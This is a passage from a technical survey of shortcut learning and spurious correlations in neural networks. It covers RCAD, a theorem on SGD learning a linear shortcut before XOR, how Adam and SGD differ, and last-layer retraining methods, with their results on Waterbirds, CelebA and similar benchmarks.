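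### A non-linear example with known noise features

A test on artificial data gives more direct evidence, because the noise features are known. Two features place each example in one of two interlocking moon-shaped regions, and the region determines its label. Another 623 features contain only Gaussian noise. Setlur and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 128 hidden units on 20,000 such examples.

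After 300 epochs, the classifier from ordinary training fitted every training example but was only 80.4% accurate on new ones. In the plane of the two informative features, its decision boundary separated the moons poorly. RCAD reached 94.9% accuracy on new examples, and its boundary followed the gap between the moons. ME-ADA reached 90.9% and adversarial training reached 78.8%.

RCAD's advantage persisted when the problem was harder. With the standard deviation of the noise raised from 0.1 to 0.75, ordinary training reached 77.8% accuracy and RCAD reached 89.6%. With 1,000 features in total and the original noise level, the accuracies were 74.3% and 87.1%. The network can lower its training loss by memorising each example's particular noise, as also happens in high-dimensional linear classifiers.

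The spurious correlations in these data are all due to chance. But the linear version of RCAD, like losses and penalties on margins, depends only on margins, so it does not inherently favor the signal over a shortcut that never disagrees with the signal in training.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of RCAD or a criticism of its proof, but later studies support its premise that networks are often confidently wrong on adversarial inputs. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that, under attack, image classifiers trained with ordinary supervised learning tend to make wrong predictions with low entropy, while those trained by reinforcement learning stay more uncertain, even when wrong.

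*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) finds that predictive entropy falls as attacks become stronger. The same happens in a linear classifier once an attack has pushed the input past the boundary, because entropy is highest at the boundary and a longer step moves the output further into the wrong class. The paper's defence also raises entropy, but by altering the attacked input rather than the network's weights. It then lowers the entropy to get a confident prediction.

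In this literature, "unlearning" can also mean removing the influence of particular training examples that someone has asked to have deleted. *Not All Wrong is Bad* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses adversarial examples for that purpose, whereas RCAD is meant to make a model forget features.

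## A two-layer network: a linear shortcut is learned first and suppresses the signal

A linear classifier can only reweight the features it is given, while a neural network builds its own during training. Some signals are useless to a linear classifier until a network has built features from them. A standard example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, where the label is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are equal, so neither input alone carries any information about the label.

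LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, add a third input, linearly correlated with the label, to the XOR problem. They prove that a two-layer network learns this shortcut first. If minority examples are rare enough, the network still hasn't learned XOR after about as much training as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

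### The XOR model

Each input x has d coordinates, all +1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂. The shortcut x₃ equals y with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of minority examples. The other d − 3 coordinates are random noise.

The average of yx is zero in every coordinate except the third, where it is 1 − 2λ. With plenty of data, a linear classifier therefore uses only the shortcut and gets every minority example wrong.

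The network has p neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

A neuron fires when wⱼ·x is positive, and its output weight aⱼ determines which class it supports. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on the logistic loss. It draws a fresh batch of examples at every step, so memorising them doesn't help.

LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's input weights into four parts:

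- **Signal part.** For a neuron with a > 0, this is the component along (1, −1) in the first two coordinates, because x₁ and x₂ differ when y = +1. For a neuron with a < 0, it is the component along (1, 1).
- **Opposing part.** This is the component along the other of those two directions, which supports the wrong class.
- **Spurious part.** This is the single weight w₃ on the shortcut.
- **Remaining part.** These are the weights on the d − 3 noise coordinates.

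Four neurons can compute XOR exactly. Two have input weights along (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and positive output weights, and the other two have input weights along (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative output weights.

### Why the shortcut starts ahead

Each neuron starts with a random input weight vector of length θ and an output weight of θ or −θ. Each component of the input vector has a typical size of θ/√d, so the signal and spurious parts start out equally small.

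While the network's outputs are close to zero, all examples have nearly the same influence. Apart from a tiny correction, the average update to the spurious weight is then

η·a·(½ − λ),

while the length of the signal part grows by

η·|a|·(√2/4)·P(|w₃ + noise| ≤ √2·‖w_sig‖),

where "noise" is the contribution of the noise coordinates to w·x. The probability P measures how often the signal decides whether the neuron fires. It matters because a neuron is linear on the examples where it fires. If the signal has no effect on firing, those examples contain (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often, and their pulls cancel.

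At the start, P is about 1/√d, so the first gradient step changes the spurious weight about √d times as much as the signal part. With d = 100 and λ = 0.1, the spurious weight changes by about 0.4ηθ and the signal part by about 0.04ηθ.

### Three phases

Both parts can grow exponentially, but the spurious part has a large head start. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, with lengths given up to constant factors:

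| Phase | Number of steps | Spurious weight | Signal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | takes the same sign as a in every neuron | hardly changes |
| Ib | log log d / η | grows exponentially and becomes the largest part | stays within a power of log d of its starting size |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | keeps growing, but more and more slowly | grows by at most a power of log d |

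Phase Ia is needed because about half the neurons start with a spurious weight of the wrong sign. These weights are so small that a few updates flip their sign.

In phase Ib, the spurious weight and the output weight reinforce each other, because each grows in proportion to the other. Solving the two update equations for small steps gives

w₃ ≈ θ·sinh(s) and |a| ≈ θ·cosh(s), with s = (½ − λ)ηt,

for a neuron with a > 0 after t steps. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the spurious weight reaches θ after about 44 steps and is then as large as all the noise weights combined. Once it is several times larger, the shortcut alone decides when the neuron fires. The neuron can no longer detect XOR, and the push on its signal part almost disappears.

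LaBonte and Muthukumar place this suppression in phase II, since their bound for phase I still allows the signal part to grow exponentially. But their formula for the signal update implies that the suppression begins earlier. If the noise weights keep a total length of about θ and their contribution is roughly Gaussian, the signal part grows by a factor of only e^(1/(1 − 2λ)) during this early stage, which is 2.7 when λ is close to zero and 3.5 when λ = 0.1. Over the same period, the spurious weight grows from θ/√d to many times θ.

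In phase II, the network predicts from the shortcut, so majority examples have a margin of about γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ. The spurious weight changes at a rate proportional to

w₃·(1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))).

The bracket is the majority group's pull minus the minority group's pull, as in the growth test for a linear classifier. It approaches e^(−γ) − λ as γ grows, so the spurious weight keeps growing only while λ is below about e^(−γ). The bound on the signal part's growth also contains the factor e^(−γ), which shrinks as γ grows. This effect is an instance of gradient starvation.

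### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 3.2 of LaBonte and Muthukumar states that, for some large constant C, accuracy at the end of phase II is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. This holds with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), under five conditions on how the settings scale as d grows:

- the step size η is well above log(d)/d^C and well below 1/log³ d,
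- the number of neurons p is well above log⁵ d and well below d^C,
- the initial scale θ is well above d^(−C/2) and well below 1/log^(5C) d,
- the batch size is well above d·log⁶(d)/θ²,
- the minority share λ is well below 1/log d.

The last condition keeps the spurious weight growing throughout phase II, which ends when γ is about log log d. It also requires the minority share to tend to zero as d grows, although the network is still trained on many minority examples.

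Margalit Glasgow showed in 2024 that a network of this kind learns XOR from about d examples, up to powers of log d, when the data has no linear shortcut. If θ shrinks only like a power of 1/log d, the theorem covers training on a similar number of examples. With a much smaller θ, the network trains on far more data and still fails on the minority group. The theorem doesn't describe what happens after phase II, so it leaves open whether much longer training would help.

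The conditions are far from ordinary settings. For d = 100 and θ = 0.01, ignoring constants, they require more than 2,000 neurons and batches of over nine billion examples. But LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same three phases in a simulation with 10 neurons, batches of 5,000 examples and λ = 0.1.

### When minority examples are more common

In further simulations with d = 100, the network learned XOR when the minority share was large enough. The spurious weights first grew exponentially and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons began to learn the signal. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly. By the end, some neurons had learned the signal and others the shortcut, with more signal neurons at larger λ.

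LaBonte and Muthukumar attribute the fall to overshooting. When γ exceeds ln((1 − λ)/λ), the minority's pull is stronger than the majority's and the spurious weight shrinks. But small steps should not overshoot this balance point by much, and in their simplified equations the spurious weight rises steadily to it when there is no signal.

A growing signal would also lower the spurious weight. If separate neurons encode the two features, the output is the sum of a signal part and a shortcut part, as in a linear classifier on the four-point data. Once the signal part is large, the balance point for the shortcut's contribution drops from ln((1 − λ)/λ) to half that value (from 2.20 to 1.10 for λ = 0.1). It stays above zero, which fits the finding that the network never fully unlearns the shortcut.

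A simplified calculation for one neuron estimates how long the signal takes to overtake the shortcut. If the spurious weight is already at its balance point, the signal part grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ)

per unit of ηt. Starting from a signal part of 0.001, the overtaking time in these units is about 18 for λ = 0.1, 84 for λ = 0.01 and 570 for λ = 0.001. These times are only rough guides. The calculation puts both features in the same neuron, whereas the simulations separate them, and it ignores the shortcut's effect on when the neuron fires. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis open.

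### Adam and gradient descent on Gaussian clusters

The optimiser also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on two-dimensional data. One class is a Gaussian cluster on the left, and the other is a pair of clusters on the right, stacked vertically. The best boundary bends around the left cluster, but a vertical line separates the classes fairly well.

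They prove that gradient descent with very small steps turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis, so the network learns the vertical line. Sign descent, which is Adam without momentum, turns the neurons that support the right-hand class towards the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The resulting boundary bends and is closer to the best one.

For neurons that support the right-hand class, the two right-hand clusters both push the weights to the right, while their upward and downward pushes partly cancel. The horizontal gradient is therefore larger, so gradient descent moves the weights farther horizontally than vertically, whereas sign descent moves them equally far in both coordinates.

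In one example from Vasudeva and colleagues, the left cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the other two at (0.225, ±0.3), all with a standard deviation of 0.1. The vertical line misclassifies about 0.62% of examples and the bent boundary about 0.07%, a gap of about 0.55 percentage points. The error rates of the networks they trained on these data differed by the same amount.

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that falls linearly with the margin, so examples don't lose influence on training as their margins grow. When Vasudeva and colleagues shrink the clusters to points, gradient descent and Adam both learn a bent boundary, though gradient descent's is straighter.

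Neither coordinate is spurious in these data. The theorem shows that sign descent uses a feature with a weaker gradient, which helps when that feature is the signal. But sign descent can also strengthen a weak spurious feature, as it does on the four-point data.

In the experiments on spurious features, the signal was usually the harder feature to learn, and Adam did better. The first row of the table shows overall accuracy for a two-layer network on digits with a coloured patch, tested with the patch colours reversed. The other rows show worst-group accuracy. Each MNIST–CIFAR image has a digit in the top half that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a car or truck in the bottom half that always agrees with it.

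| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with reversed patch colours | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| MNIST–CIFAR | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| MNIST–CIFAR, last layer refitted on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. Adam's large gains are on the two text tasks, where it is already the usual choice. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also lower (73.0% compared with 83.7%), so part of the gap may come from SGD training the language model poorly. In the published version, Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the step size, momentum and weight decay for each optimiser and still found better worst-group accuracy with Adam.

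On artificial data with a simple spurious feature and a complex signal, networks trained with SGD and Adam both learned the spurious feature early. The SGD network kept it while gradually learning some of the signal. The Adam network soon lost much of the spurious feature, and its test accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 89.6% for SGD.

### The signal is often already in the network

On MNIST–CIFAR, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 14.2% to 84.7% for the network trained with Adam. The network's features already distinguished cars from trucks, but its last layer relied on the digits. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) built a method on this observation.

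They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds with their usual backgrounds and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. A network trained with a 95% correlation between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. With a 100% correlation, and so no minority examples in training, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual backgrounds and 94% on grey. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features.

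A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 75.2% on the usual backgrounds, although it could not have learned the correlation. Unfamiliar clutter in the picture can therefore also lower worst-group accuracy.

The method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network by ordinary training.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer and discard that layer.
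3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set with equally many examples from each group.

Kirichenko and colleagues average ten such fits on different balanced subsets and use a penalty that favours using few features. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with group DRO, which trains the whole network to lower the worst group's loss and requires group labels for all the training data. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

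| Data set | Ordinary training | Refitted last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

On three of the four data sets, refitting the last layer nearly matches or beats group DRO, using group labels only on the validation data. It works less well when the features themselves are biased towards the wrong cue. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. On images where shape and texture conflict, one such network classified by shape 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without their usual texture raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

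### When refitting works and when it falls short

Some studies found gains even when the data used for refitting had the same group imbalance as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) used experiments to rule out their initial explanation, that gradient descent was moving the new layer towards a more robust max-margin classifier. The new layer was still far from the max-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin poorly predicted its test accuracy.

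Group balance explained the gains much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the refitting data. Refitting helped substantially only when the refitting data was better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when the refitting data was less balanced. Methods that seem to work without group labels often improve the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong. Equal groups aren't always best, however, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1.

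A linear classifier can also do better on an earlier layer than on the last one. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of earlier layers. When fitted only to data from the training distribution, the classifier on the best earlier layer had a worst-group accuracy of 87.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.4% for a refitted last layer. On CelebA the figures were 82.0% and 56.0%, and on a version of CelebA with several spurious features they were 46.0% and 20.8%.

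Uselis and Oh chose the layer using validation data from the shifted distribution, so the method still needs some of that data. When they also used plenty of it for fitting, the advantage on Waterbirds disappeared, with 94.0% for the second-to-last set of features and 93.9% for the last. They suggest that the last features are too specialised to the training data. In CelebA, new minority examples were further from their own group's training examples in the last features than in earlier ones.

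### Which linear results apply to the last layer

When the rest of the network is frozen, the last layer is a linear classifier, so for two classes the growth test applies exactly. If the features separate the classes, the max-margin limit of gradient descent also applies, as does the result that reweighting doesn't change this limit.

But that limit may not describe a real run well. Hill and colleagues found that weighting the loss by class could work as well as discarding examples, probably because training stopped long before the limit or the features did not separate the classes. The penalty Kirichenko and colleagues use also leads to a different solution from the ordinary max-margin classifier.

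Theorems about particular data distributions may not apply to other data. The result that equal margins isolate the signal requires at least as many examples as features, but Hill and colleagues refit on a fifth of the Waterbirds training set, about 960 examples, and the network has 2,048 features. The whitening theorem of Holstege and colleagues also assumes a specific distribution.

A network's features can also differ systematically between images it has trained on and new images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on held-out data works much better than refitting on the training data.

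No result about linear classifiers guarantees that the frozen features contain the signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that refitting works by giving more weight to the neurons that carry the signal, which fits their simulations with a larger minority share. Under the conditions of their theorem, however, the shortcut determines whether a neuron fires, for almost every neuron. For a given value of the shortcut, the network's features are therefore almost always linear in the inputs, so a new last layer would recover almost none of the XOR signal, even if fitted to plenty of balanced data.

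Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar on MNIST–CIFAR. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, refitting recovered the cars and trucks poorly. With 99% agreement, refitting came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the digits. In the same setting, Vasudeva and colleagues reached only 60% with SGD and 71% with Adam, so the amount of signal left to recover also depends on how the network was trained.
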